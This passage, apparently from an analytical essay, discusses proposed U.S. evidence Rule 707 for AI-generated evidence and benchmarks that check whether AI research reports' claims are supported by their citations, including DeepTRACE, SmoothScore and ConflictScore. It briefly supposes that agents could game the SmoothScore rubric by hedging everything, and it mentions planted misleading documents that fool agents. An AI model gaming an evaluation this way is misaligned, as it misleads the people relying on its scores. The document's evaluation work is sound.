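- an expert must satisfy the judge and also testify at trial, where the other side can ask questions.

Members preferred the second version, which also requires advance notice to the other side and copies Rule 702's requirements into the new rule instead of referring to them. The changes were large enough to need another round of public comment, and members wanted to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers first. In its report for the Standing Committee's June meeting, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) therefore recommended no action for the time being. By then, the earliest the rule could take effect was more than three years away, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE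 707 Stalls* (2026).

The note to the new draft lists points for a judge to consider, including whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have tested the system. If nobody can explain how the AI reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the evidence hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors.

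Validation only helps if the tests resemble the case. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in 1,000 comparisons. That may be good enough for comparing one suspect with one photograph. But if the police search a database of a million faces, the program will return about 1,000 wrong matches. A low error rate in one-to-one tests is then little help in judging whether the defendant is one of them.

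These points mostly concern the system, whereas the English checklist covers flaws in a particular opinion. An AI report should be checked in both ways. Even if tests showed that an agent's conclusions followed from its sources in 95% of reports, the manufacturer would still have to find out whether the report on the four-day week was among the other 5%.

### The October meeting

The committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting began with a panel on deepfakes, convincing fabrications made with AI. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee she didn't believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Devin Norder of Meta said people can't tell the output of recent models from authentic material.

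A suspected deepfake raises a different question from the one Rule 707 addresses. The judge has to decide whether the recording is genuine, much as a reader may have to decide whether a cited source exists. A separate draft, Rule 901(c), would require the challenger to produce evidence of fabrication first. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic.

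The committee had postponed a deepfake rule partly because of a survey of federal judges, in which only 15 of the 931 respondents had faced a deepfake challenge (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake*, 2026). The survey is good evidence that judges rarely have to rule on such challenges, but it is weak evidence that fakes are rare, because nobody challenges a fake they haven't noticed. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to another person's indictment. The committee heard about it only because a judge mentioned it in the survey. Nobody has established that AI produced the recordings, but the case shows how a count of challenges can miss fabricated evidence.

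The committee doesn't appear to have announced a decision on Rule 707 since the meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules, amid worries about burdens on lawyers and how to define AI. Bellin writes that the federal proposal "did not survive its public comment period". That is true of the wording published in 2025, but too strong if it refers to the whole idea, because the committee had redrafted the rule and kept it under study. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.

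### Objections to the rule, and to a rubric

Some critics think courts don't need Rule 707. The American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio (2026). The Justice Department warned in a letter that the rule would probably "create problems where few problems currently exist", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026). But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee in May that defenders already see AI analysis offered without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar said the same, especially about criminal cases.

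The redundancy objection is weak against a rubric for AI reports. A judge who dislikes a piece of AI evidence can use other rules, but when a manufacturer orders a report from a research agent, usually no one has checked the reasoning before it arrives.

A critic also objected to Rule 702's vocabulary in testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its January hearing, arguing that readers shouldn't have to translate terms meant for human witnesses into "the world of machines, models and algorithms". The committee's reporter answered that separate standards would be confusing, because an expert who relied on AI would have to meet both. The critic still has a point, because Rule 702(d) requires a reliable application of a method, and it may be unclear what method a language model used. A rubric can avoid most of this difficulty by scoring the written argument,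 which readers can examine whether a person or a machine produced it.

### How much the rule would cover

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. The rule would not have covered a printed email, though, because it applied only to material that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Lawyers might still have had to argue about what the rule covered, and the exemption for simple scientific instruments would have given them another vague phrase to dispute.

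The new draft drops the exemption and replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". It borrows a 2020 statute's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of human objectives. Read literally, this definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. The Justice Department also objected that many tools common in court combine AI with other technology, and that the department defines AI differently.

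Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, had suggested the phrase "computer-generated conclusions". Her wording draws a better line because it depends on what a party wants the jury to believe, not on how the software works. Owens gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that extracts data from phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but if an AI tool uses that copy to infer the owner's key contacts, its output is an opinion and needs testing.

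A rubric for "AI reports" would run into the same problem of definition, since people edit agents' drafts and agents summarize documents that people wrote. Roth's approach solves this by letting the rubric apply to any conclusion presented as supported by sources. The claim that a four-day week will raise factory productivity by 8% has the same gap whether an agent or a consultant wrote it. A report that only lists what each study found has no such conclusion, so a reader only needs to check that it describes the studies correctly.

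### Whether the rule would encourage weak evidence

Critics also feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage lawyers to leave the expert out. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the text was likely to bring more unreliable evidence into trials. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", because a judge can admit an AI's conclusion through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702.

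Roth's reply shows that Rule 707 wouldn't create the loophole, but lawyers might still use AI evidence more often once a rule set out how to get it admitted. The committee tried to reduce that risk in its new draft by normally requiring an expert. It wrote in the accompanying note that the standards will ordinarily be impossible to meet without one. Some commenters wanted no exceptions, while others thought a strict requirement would become outdated as validation improved.

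This objection applies fully to a rubric. People already act on AI reports without asking a specialist, and a good score could make them more willing to. If the report on the four-day week scored nine out of ten, losing one point for ignoring the factory study, the manufacturer might skip a single-factory trial it would otherwise have run.

### Whether anyone can question the machine

A lawyer can ask a human expert why a study is missing or an assumption is safe. In its draft note, the committee accepts that the inability to cross-examine an AI is a concern. It suggests that the other side could bring its own expert or show that the system has given inconsistent answers, and that judges could warn jurors not to assume a machine is reliable. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether these measures are enough. Machine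 evidence might satisfy the judge before trial and then reach a jury with no expert present to question.

An expert witness would only partly solve this. The expert could explain how developers trained and tested the system, but might not know why it reached this particular result.

Bellin would use hearsay law instead. A witness generally can't repeat what another person said outside court as proof that it is true, and he would extend that restriction to witnesses repeating AI output. The committee thought hearsay law a poor match, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI. That doesn't fully answer Bellin, because hearsay law also has exceptions for statements made in circumstances that suggest they are reliable, such as routine business records. Courts admit many of these without questioning the person who made them. Bellin thinks the same framework could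 sort good AI evidence from bad.

Someone evaluating an AI report can't cross-examine its author either, but they can at least check the argument it sets out. A face-recognition program may give a juror only a name and a similarity score, which leaves the juror little to go on besides the program's error rate.

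## Checking each sentence against its citation

A deep research report can contain a hundred citations, and few readers will open them all. Researchers have automated the work with a citation-support check, which tests whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the share of claims that pass as the standard measure of factual accuracy for these reports.

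The check has three steps:

1. Split the report into claims, usually one per sentence, and record which sources each claim cites.
2. Fetch the cited pages.
3. Ask an LLM judge whether each page supports its claim.

The second step has to check the report against the original pages, because an agent's notes may already contain errors. Hirsch and colleagues traced one such error through AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia. A search tool summarized several articles about a new U.S. Space Force office and added a commitment, found in none of them, to share tracking data with civilian users. One agent copied the claim into its notes, and another put a version of it in the final report, citing real articles about the office. A judge that compared the report only with the notes would have accepted the claim.

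### DeepTRACE's two matrices

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine AI search and research systems. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and marked each one as relevant to the question or as filler, such as "That's a great question!" The researchers then fetched the full text of the sources, leaving out the roughly 15% whose addresses returned an error. A statement whose only support was behind a paywall would therefore look unsupported.

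Two tables were built for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation matrix marks which sources each statement cites, and the factual-support matrix marks which sources support the statement, whether or not it cites them. GPT-5 filled in the factual-support matrices, making about 80,000 judgments in all.

The main score comes from the second matrix:

unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ all relevant statements

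In the researchers' example, an answer has seven statements and five sources. One statement is filler, which leaves six. Only statement 3 has no support in any of the sources, so the score is 1/6, or about 17%.

Comparing the two matrices gives a second score, citation accuracy. The same answer has seven citations, and the cited source supports the statement in four of them, so its citation accuracy is 4/7, or about 57%. Two of the three bad citations belong to statement 3. The other belongs to statement 6, which cites source 4 although a different source on the list supports it. That mistake lowers citation accuracy, but statement 6 still counts as supported.

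The table gives the results for the five deep research products, as they stood in August 2025.

| Product | Relevant statements | Unsupported, among relevant statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 87.5% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 12.4% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat deep research | 45.5% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 13.2% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
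| Perplexity deep research | 22.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The products differ greatly, but the exact figures deserve some caution. When two people repeated 100 of the judgments by hand, their answers correlated only moderately with GPT-5's (0.62). GPT-5 also judged a product built on GPT-5, and that product ranked first. Gemini's citation accuracy is 40.3% in the paper's text but ten percentage points higher in its table.

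The filler rule matters even more, because the judge counted only about three of the roughly 24 statements in an average Gemini answer as relevant, so the 53.6% describes a small part of each answer. Perplexity's figures are hard to reconcile. Its answers averaged about six citations, of which 58% were accurate, and a citation can be accurate only if the source supports the statement. Yet almost none of its relevant statements had any support. For both figures to be right, nearly all the accurate citations would have to be in sentences the judge dismissed as filler, even though sentences with citations almost always count as relevant under its instructions.

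### Deeper searches, less accurate sentences

Onweller and colleagues found that a cited page often doesn't support the claim, even when the link works and the page is relevant. With GPT-5.4, for example, almost every link worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% of the claims passed the factual check.

They also varied the number of tool calls (typically searches or page fetches) that two of the models could make, from 2 to 150. GPT-5.4's factual score fell from 78.6% at 2 calls to 16.7% at 150, with more than half of the drop coming between 2 and 10 calls. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The shares of links that worked and pages that were relevant both stayed above 92%, so the models kept finding suitable pages but reported them less accurately.

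The researchers blame information overload, meaning that a model with more pages to combine is more likely to cite the wrong page for a fact. That is plausible, but they didn't hold the claims constant. A report written after two searches may make fewer and simpler claims, which are easier to get right. Its score of 78.6% may also come from a small sample, since 11 passes out of 14 would produce it.

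A report with a lower score per sentence isn't necessarily worse than one with a higher score. If a report on the four-day week left out the factory study, it would be a worse report, but its sentences about the other studies would still score perfectly.

### Strict and lenient support

Many claims contain several points, and a source may support only some of them. DeepTRACE's judge could rate support as "full", "partial" or "none", but each cell in the support matrix is either marked or empty, so the scores depend on whether "partial" counted as support.

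In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much that choice matters. They gave 14 models 222 clinical questions and sections of guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told the models to back every claim with an exact quotation. The judge saw only the question, the claim and the quotations. A claim passed strict scoring only if the quotations supported every point in it, and passed lenient scoring if they supported it at least partly.

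In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The claim passes the lenient test but fails the strict one because the quotation covered the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

Strict support ranged from 33.8% for Kimi K3 to 79.0% for GPT-5 mini, while lenient support ranged from 83.1% to 100%. GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 5 were nearly tied under lenient scoring, at 99.8% and 99.7%, but Opus 5 scored only 37.8% under strict scoring, 41 points below GPT-5 mini. The judge agreed closely with two human raters, although both had co-authored the study.

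A claim can fail the strict check even when the guideline supports it. When the researchers searched the sections that the models had read, they found most of the missing evidence, and the share of all Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of its 401 strict failures added details, such as the starting week, that weren't in the quotation. Another 49 made a recommendation stronger or applied it to more patients than the quotation did, and five turned an association into a cause. Those 54 overclaims are much more likely to mislead a doctor than a quotation that ends too soon, but the strict score counts all 401 failures equally.

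Counting partial support as support can reverse a ranking. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) scored each pair of claim and source as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. They published the average score and the share of pairs with full support. The average equals the share with full support minus the share with none, so the share with at least partial support can be calculated from their figures. For OpenAI, 71% of pairs had full support and the average score was 0.49, so 22% had no support and 78% had at least partial support.

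| Product | Average score | Full support (strict) | Full or partial support (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.49 | 71% | 78% |
| Qwen | 0.55 | 69% | 86% |
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 56% | 86% |
| Gemini | 0.46 | 55% | 91% |

OpenAI ranks first under strict scoring and last under lenient scoring, and the reverse is true for Gemini. Qwen leads on the average, the measure Fan and colleagues used to compare their judge with human experts. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which develops Qwen. A published support score is hard to interpret unless readers know how it counts partial support.

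### Combining sources without adding premises

Fan and colleagues tested a claim separately against each source it cited, which underrates claims that combine sources. Suppose one page reports that a group of firms raised output by 8%, and another reports that the same firms cut their hours by 20%. A report can correctly conclude that output per hour rose by 35%, though neither page contains that figure. A judge that reads one page at a time will find only partial support. Letting the judge combine the pages allows it to do the arithmetic, but it may also fill in something that neither page contains.

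*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, covers this in its instructions to the judge: "Joint evidence may support a claim, but do not infer missing premises." Under this rule, the judge may divide 1.08 by 0.8, because both numbers are in the sources, but may not assume that factories respond to a shorter week as software firms do. That assumption would be the same fault the U.S. Supreme Court found in *Kumho*, where the tire expert's argument needed a premise he hadn't supported.

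The judge is also instructed to record partial support when a source supports only one part of a claim. If the judge finds better evidence elsewhere, it may record that the claim is true, but it may not upgrade its verdict on the original citation. A citation-support check can't detect a false source, so a report that cited and accurately repeated one of the misleading documents planted by Zhu and colleagues would pass.

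A Gemini report on removing alcohol from wine described a machine called a spinning cone column. The report gave the machine's operating temperatures and claimed that it recovers all of the aroma, but cited a study of a different process, GoLo. The judge lowered the report's evidence score from 4 to 3 out of 5.

There is little evidence yet on how much the rule about missing premises helps. Wu and colleagues didn't test the judge without it. Their whole evaluation matched a human reviewer's preferences in 69 of 80 pairs of reports, both with and without the results of checking sources. But people also prefer reports for their coverage or readability, so overall preferences are a poor measure of whether verdicts on single claims improved. The judge also checks only claims it predicts will affect a score, so the rule applies to a conclusion only if the judge selects it.

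### The four-day-week report under the check

Suppose the report on the four-day week consists of four sentences.

| Sentence | Source it cites | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forty software firms that volunteered for a four-day week reported 8% more output | Software study | Fully |
| A trial of 200 nurses measured sick leave | Nurse trial | Fully |
| A factory study found no change in productivity | Factory study | Fully |
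| A four-day week will raise manufacturing productivity by about 8% | None, or the software study | Depends on the check |

The three sentences about the studies pass under any reasonable rule. The conclusion has two ways to escape.

A report's conclusion may have no citation. Onweller and colleagues used a program that tests only claims paired with citations. A citation also covers the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, but a conclusion that comes after the last citation has nothing to pair with, so the program doesn't test it. Hirsch and colleagues first ask a judge which sentences need a citation. The judge's instructions exempt summaries and conclusions based on earlier text, and any inference drawn from that text. Under a later instruction in the same study, a report's conclusions do need evidence, but by then the judge has already dropped the exempt sentences. The exemption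 is partly reasonable, since a writer shouldn't have to repeat ten citations in a closing summary. But it assumes that the conclusion follows from the earlier text, which is what an evaluator looking for an inferential gap needs to find out.

DeepTRACE handles this case better because it compares every relevant statement with every listed source, cited or not. The judge could still exclude the conclusion by classifying it as filler. The judge's instructions list conclusions as an example of filler, although this covers only conclusions that contain no information.

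The conclusion can also pass the check if it cites the software study, which does concern a four-day week, a gain and a figure of 8%. The only unsupported words would be "manufacturing" and "productivity", which are what the manufacturer asked about. A lenient judge would find partial support and pass the conclusion. The judge in the study by Hirsch and colleagues might even call it fully supported, because its instructions require only that "most information" in the statement come from the source.

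A strict check would flag the conclusion if it covered that sentence, required support for every part of it, and didn't let the judge assume that factories resemble software firms. The conclusion would then fail because the software study contains nothing about factories.

An average can still hide a failed conclusion. In the four-sentence report, one failure makes 25% of the statements unsupported. But a real report might surround the same conclusion with 39 accurate sentences about studies, which would lower the share to 2.5%. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give their best rating, "acceptable", to anything below 10%. The report would receive that rating even though the manufacturer would act on the one sentence that failed. An evaluator should therefore record the verdict on the conclusion separately.

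A strict judge that reads only the cited page can find that the software study doesn't cover factories. But it will miss the strongest objection, that the factory study is evidence against the conclusion, because the conclusion doesn't cite that study. To catch this, the judge has to score the conclusion against all three studies together.

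## SmoothScore and conclusions stronger than their evidence

Singha Roy and colleagues built SmoothScore, a tool that compares each of a report's main conclusions with everything the report cites. They call the fault it measures "smoothing", because the agent turns uneven evidence into one confident story. A smoothed claim meets three conditions:

- it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence;
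- some of that evidence supports at least part of the conclusion;
- the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

The four-day-week report's conclusion meets all three, since the software study at least reports a gain.

### How SmoothScore works

SmoothScore has five steps. A small model, GPT-5-mini, does the first four, and GPT-5 does the last.

1. **Extract the conclusions.** The model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. It has to keep any hedge or condition that the report attached to them.
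2. **Collect evidence.** Two agents read each cited document in full. A support agent looks for findings that back the claim, and a skeptic agent looks for findings that contradict or limit it. Both must copy out an exact quotation for each finding.
3. **List the aspects.** The model lists the topics on which the documents bear on the claim, such as cost or accuracy, and merges duplicates.
4. **Assign the evidence.** The model files each finding under one aspect, so that evidence for and against the same point sits together.
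5. **Score the claim.** An LLM judge reads the claim and the sorted evidence, and gives a score from 1 to 5.

One test question asked which of two ways of building models that handle both text and images looks more promising. An OpenAI model, Luna 5.6, favored turning images into tokens, word-like units that a language model can predict, over building on Stable Diffusion, which makes images by removing noise. Its report cited the paper on Emu3, a token-based model. In that paper, the support agent found that human raters preferred Emu3's images to those of SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model, but the skeptic agent found that Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automatic test. Other cited papers reported diffusion or hybrid models that needed less computing power. The judge gave the claim a 4.

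The score reflects the smallest change that would make the claim faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat; the conclusion otherwise stands |
| 3 | Change an important part of the claim, such as its scope, its comparison or its confidence |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Singha Roy's group calls a claim "materially smoothed" if it scores 3 or more and "severely smoothed" if it scores 4 or more. The four-day-week conclusion would probably get a 5, since the only factory study found no change and nothing else in the report concerns manufacturing.

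The judge is not allowed to decide by counting findings. In one case the agents collected 61 findings for a claim and 77 against it, and the claim still scored 2. The claim was only that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, would become "a mainstream component" of training for reasoning models. Most of the 77 findings showed that the method has limits or that other methods also work, and a method can be mainstream despite both. Under the rubric, the judge must first work out what kind of evidence could refute the claim, because one sound counterexample refutes a claim that something always happens but not a claim that it can happen.

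### Results for seven systems

The researchers tested seven systems on 125 questions, chosen from four existing collections because they require combining many documents. Four were general models with web search: OpenAI's Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The others were Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. The seven systems' reports yielded about 5,700 conclusions in total.

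Each cell in the table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more, followed by the share that scored 4 or more.

| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 5.6 | 27% / 2% | 25% / 1% | 25% / 2% | 25% / 3% |
| Luna 5.6 | 29% / 3% | 32% / 4% | 23% / 2% | 23% / 4% |
| Opus 5.5 | 51% / 4% | 45% / 3% | 52% / 8% | 54% / 5% |
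| Sonnet 5 | 60% / 6% | 46% / 5% | 54% / 7% | 58% / 9% |
| DR Tulu | 61% / 7% | 68% / 13% | 59% / 9% | 62% / 12% |
| QUEST | 55% / 12% | 64% / 17% | 68% / 22% | 73% / 23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% / 35% | 90% / 31% | 85% / 23% | 92% / 35% |

Even the best systems drew materially smoothed conclusions about a quarter of the time. The differences between systems are large and consistent across all four collections. However, more than half of the conclusions answer questions about AI research, so the rates could be different for other subjects, such as factories.

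Gemini also cited the most documents, about 39 per report on ResearcherBench compared with Luna's 9. This could make the comparison unfair, because the skeptic agent searches only the cited documents and has more chances to find an objection when there are more of them. The evidence is mostly against this explanation. QUEST cited about as few documents as Luna but smoothed far more, and within any one system, reports with more citations scored hardly any worse (the pooled correlation was 0.03).

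Like a citation-support check, SmoothScore can miss a one-sided search, because a system can score well by citing only the studies that support its conclusion.

### Three ways of claiming too much

Singha Roy and colleagues describe three patterns that recur across the systems, though they don't report how common each one is.

**Unsupported composition** means combining findings that are each sound into a conclusion that nobody has tested. One report claimed that using three computation-saving techniques together ensures that enormous models can run without becoming much slower. The sources showed that each technique can save time in some settings, but none tested all three together. Each technique also adds some work, which could cancel part of the savings. The missing premise is that the savings add up. The judge gave this claim a 3.

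**Scope expansion** drops the conditions under which a result held. A report claimed that models based on self-attention, the mechanism behind most language models, need "substantially fewer parameters" and are "less prone to overfitting" (learning the quirks of the training data). In the sources, some image models of this type did well with less computing power in particular comparisons. But they often had at least as many parameters as competing models, and they could overfit more when training data was limited. This claim scored 4. The four-day-week report makes the same mistake.

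**Premature closure** means presenting an open question as settled. In federated learning, several institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. One claim was that a new technique "fundamentally resolves" the difficulty caused by differences between the institutions' data, while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the sources, the technique reduces both the difficulty and the privacy risk, but performance still falls as the data become more different, and attacks on privacy remain possible. The judge gave this claim a 5. The ballistics expert who was 100% certain of a match made a similar mistake.

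A single claim can fit more than one pattern. Gemini wrote that combining satellite signals with motion sensors and laser mapping means a fake GPS signal "fundamentally cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead". The researchers classify this as unsupported composition, but the wording also presents an open question as settled, since the sources document cases in which the combined system fails.

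The wording of the question also seems to matter. When asked which of two approaches is more promising and why, an agent tends to pick one and drop the qualifications that would weaken its choice. Broad requests for an overview also lead agents to generalize from one result to a whole topic. Both observations come from reading examples, not from an experiment, but a user can easily act on the first by asking what the evidence shows about each approach instead of which is more promising.

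### How far to trust the scores

To test the LLM judge, two of the researchers independently scored the same 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. They gave identical scores to 58% of the claims. The judge's scores matched those of one researcher, Annotator 1, on 56%, about as often as the other researcher's did.

The researchers also stress that the judge was within one point of Annotator 1 on 93% of the claims. But most scores fall in a narrow range, which makes agreement within one point easy to reach. Someone who gave a 2 to every claim Luna made on ResearcherBench, without reading any of them, would be within one point of the judge on 97%.

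Annotator 1 confirmed a problem in only 62% of the claims that SmoothScore's judge had scored 3 or more. If the same rate held for Sonnet 5 on ResearcherBench, the annotator would confirm problems in about 37% of its conclusions, compared with the 60% that the judge flagged. The annotator would presumably also flag some claims that the judge had passed, so the true share could lie between these figures or outside them. A SmoothScore flag is a good reason to reread a conclusion but not enough reason to reject it.

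Other LLM judges applied the same rubric much more harshly. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched Annotator 1's score on 27% of the claims, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 19%.

| Scorer | Luna 5.6 | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 (the judge used in the study) | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

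All four ranked the systems in the same order but disagreed about how bad the claims were, much as two courts in *Rutledge* could read the same reports and set different thresholds. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any estimate of the percentage of claims that are materially smoothed.

The table also makes it unlikely that Luna leads because GPT-5 favors another OpenAI model. GPT-5 scored Luna 1.33 points above Gemini, a wider gap than the annotator's 0.75, but the judges from Google and Anthropic gave Luna even larger leads of 1.50 and 1.54 points.

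The rubric may cause some of the disagreement. Its first instruction is to score a claim by the smallest repair it needs. Later it states that the repair labels "are not the test" and that the judge should compare the evidence for and against the central point. These instructions can lead to different scores. When strong evidence lies on both sides, a judge following the first instruction might rewrite the conclusion as a mixed one and give it a 4, but under the later instruction the same judge could call it "arguably correct but contested", which scores 3.

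The annotator study also tested only the final score. Under the rubric, the judge treats the collected quotations as all the evidence, so it can apply the rubric perfectly and still be wrong if the skeptic agent overlooked the main objection.

### Citing pages without opening them

Singha Roy and colleagues also checked whether the agents had opened the pages they cited. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of them (95 of 496) and relied on search snippets for the rest, each typically a short paragraph of about 585 characters. Sonnet 5 opened 2% (34 of 1,458). Each system wrote more than 40 of its 65 reports without opening any of the pages it cited.

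Sonnet 5 may have read more than the 2% figure suggests. Anthropic's search tool returns page content to the model in encrypted form, so the researchers could count only the pages that the model fetched separately.

A snippet may leave out the sentence that limits a finding, and even an abstract can mislead. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an LLM rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of their articles. The claim was weaker in the discussion section than in the abstract in six of the eight journals he tested, all except those for the humanities and social sciences. All the ratings came from one model, and nobody compared them with human readings. Thelwall defends this by arguing that the model's reading is the one users receive.

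Opening pages isn't enough by itself, though. QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited on ResearcherBench and still smoothed more than half of its conclusions. A second model read each page and gave QUEST only extracts, chosen to match what QUEST had said it was looking for. An agent that asks only for support is unlikely to receive the objections.

### Supplying documents and instructions

An experiment on 61 of the ResearcherBench questions gives better evidence about causes. The researchers had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports again under different conditions. In some, the agent received the full text of the documents its first report had cited, with web search turned off. Some also included instructions to state the conditions under which a result held, point out disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger claim, and avoid conclusive language unless the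 sources clearly warranted it.

| What the agent received | Luna 5.6: materially smoothed | Sonnet 5: materially smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Documents and instructions together cut the share by more than the sum of their separate effects. For Luna, instructions alone cut it by about 4 percentage points and documents alone by 6, but the two together cut it by 17. This makes sense because an agent can't state a study's conditions if it has never seen them, and an agent that has seen them may leave them out unless asked to include them.

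The agents didn't improve just by drawing fewer conclusions. The number of conclusions in Luna's reports fell only slightly, from 416 in the original condition to 378 with both documents and instructions, while the number of materially smoothed conclusions fell from about 122 to 46.

One of the repaired claims concerned models that keep learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. With web search alone, the agent wrote that protection for old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although some of its sources reported success with freezing. That claim scored 4. With documents and instructions, the agent still gave the useful advice to protect old knowledge, but it listed both freezing and softer methods instead of stating a preference that the sources didn't justify. That version scored 1.

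Other repairs went less well. When Luna compared two papers on training methods, it first wrote that one of them, LIMO, "appears stronger" on benchmarks. That answer scored 4. Given the documents, Luna explained that the two papers had tested their models differently, so their results didn't show which was better. This answer scored 1 and is clearly the best of the three. With the instructions added, Luna called LIMO "more explanatory and curation-focused". That answer scored 3 and no longer compares the results.

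The instructions also name almost exactly the faults that SmoothScore penalizes, so some of the improvement may come from agents writing to satisfy the rubric. An agent could lower its score by hedging everything, since the rubric penalizes claims that are too strong but not ones that are too weak. The experiment shows that agents can follow these instructions when they have the evidence, but a separate test would have to show whether readers make better decisions with the revised reports.

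The researchers ran one test with an outside standard. They asked Luna and Sonnet 5 to revise their reports using the quotations that SmoothScore had collected, then had GPT-5 score the results against criteria written by experts for ResearcherBench. Luna's score rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12.0, slightly more than when they revised with the full documents. Revising without any new material added only 0.4 and 1.1 points. For Luna, the quotations came to about 11,000 tokens per report, compared with 117,000 for the full documents. However, the revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals, which gave them more chances to satisfy the criteria.

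### ConflictScore

SmoothScore's closest relative is a simpler tool that looks only for disagreement between sources. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split a report into small factual claims and have an LLM compare each claim with each document separately. The LLM labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The tool then calculates two numbers:

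- the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts;
- the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents).

Lower is better for both numbers. In the researchers' example, four of six claims are supported by some documents and contradicted by others, so the first number is 0.67. Under an older method, which counts a claim as correct if any document supports it, the same answer would get a perfect score.

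ConflictScore would flag the bad conclusion in the four-sentence report on the four-day week. The software study partly supports the conclusion, which counts as support, and the factory study contradicts it. The nurse trial is irrelevant. The conclusion's ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. No documents contradict the other three sentences, so the report scores 0.25 on the first measure and 0.125 on the second.

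Without the factory study, however, both scores would fall to zero, and the report would look perfect even though its conclusion was no better supported. Singha Roy and colleagues make the general objection that a claim can leave out something important even when every cited document supports it. Counting partial support as support makes the problem worse. ConflictScore also gives every document equal weight, so a careless blog post counts as much as a large trial.

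The tool does well at its narrower job of deciding whether documents conflict, and was correct on 93% of 2,293 test claims. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the answer key.

They also tested whether instructions help, and their result seems to contradict SmoothScore's. Three models were given the conflicting documents on 100 disputed topics and wrote short reports. Replacing a plain request with detailed rules about hedging and pointing out conflicts changed the share of disputed claims from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B.

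The way ConflictScore splits sentences may explain this. A model told to attribute its claims might write that one source recommends a practice and another advises against it. The tool can split that sentence into two claims, each with a document against it, and count both as disputed. Liu's group suggests this explanation but hasn't tested it. SmoothScore's first step avoids the problem by keeping a conclusion together with its caveats. The two studies also used different models, so they don't establish how much instructions can help.

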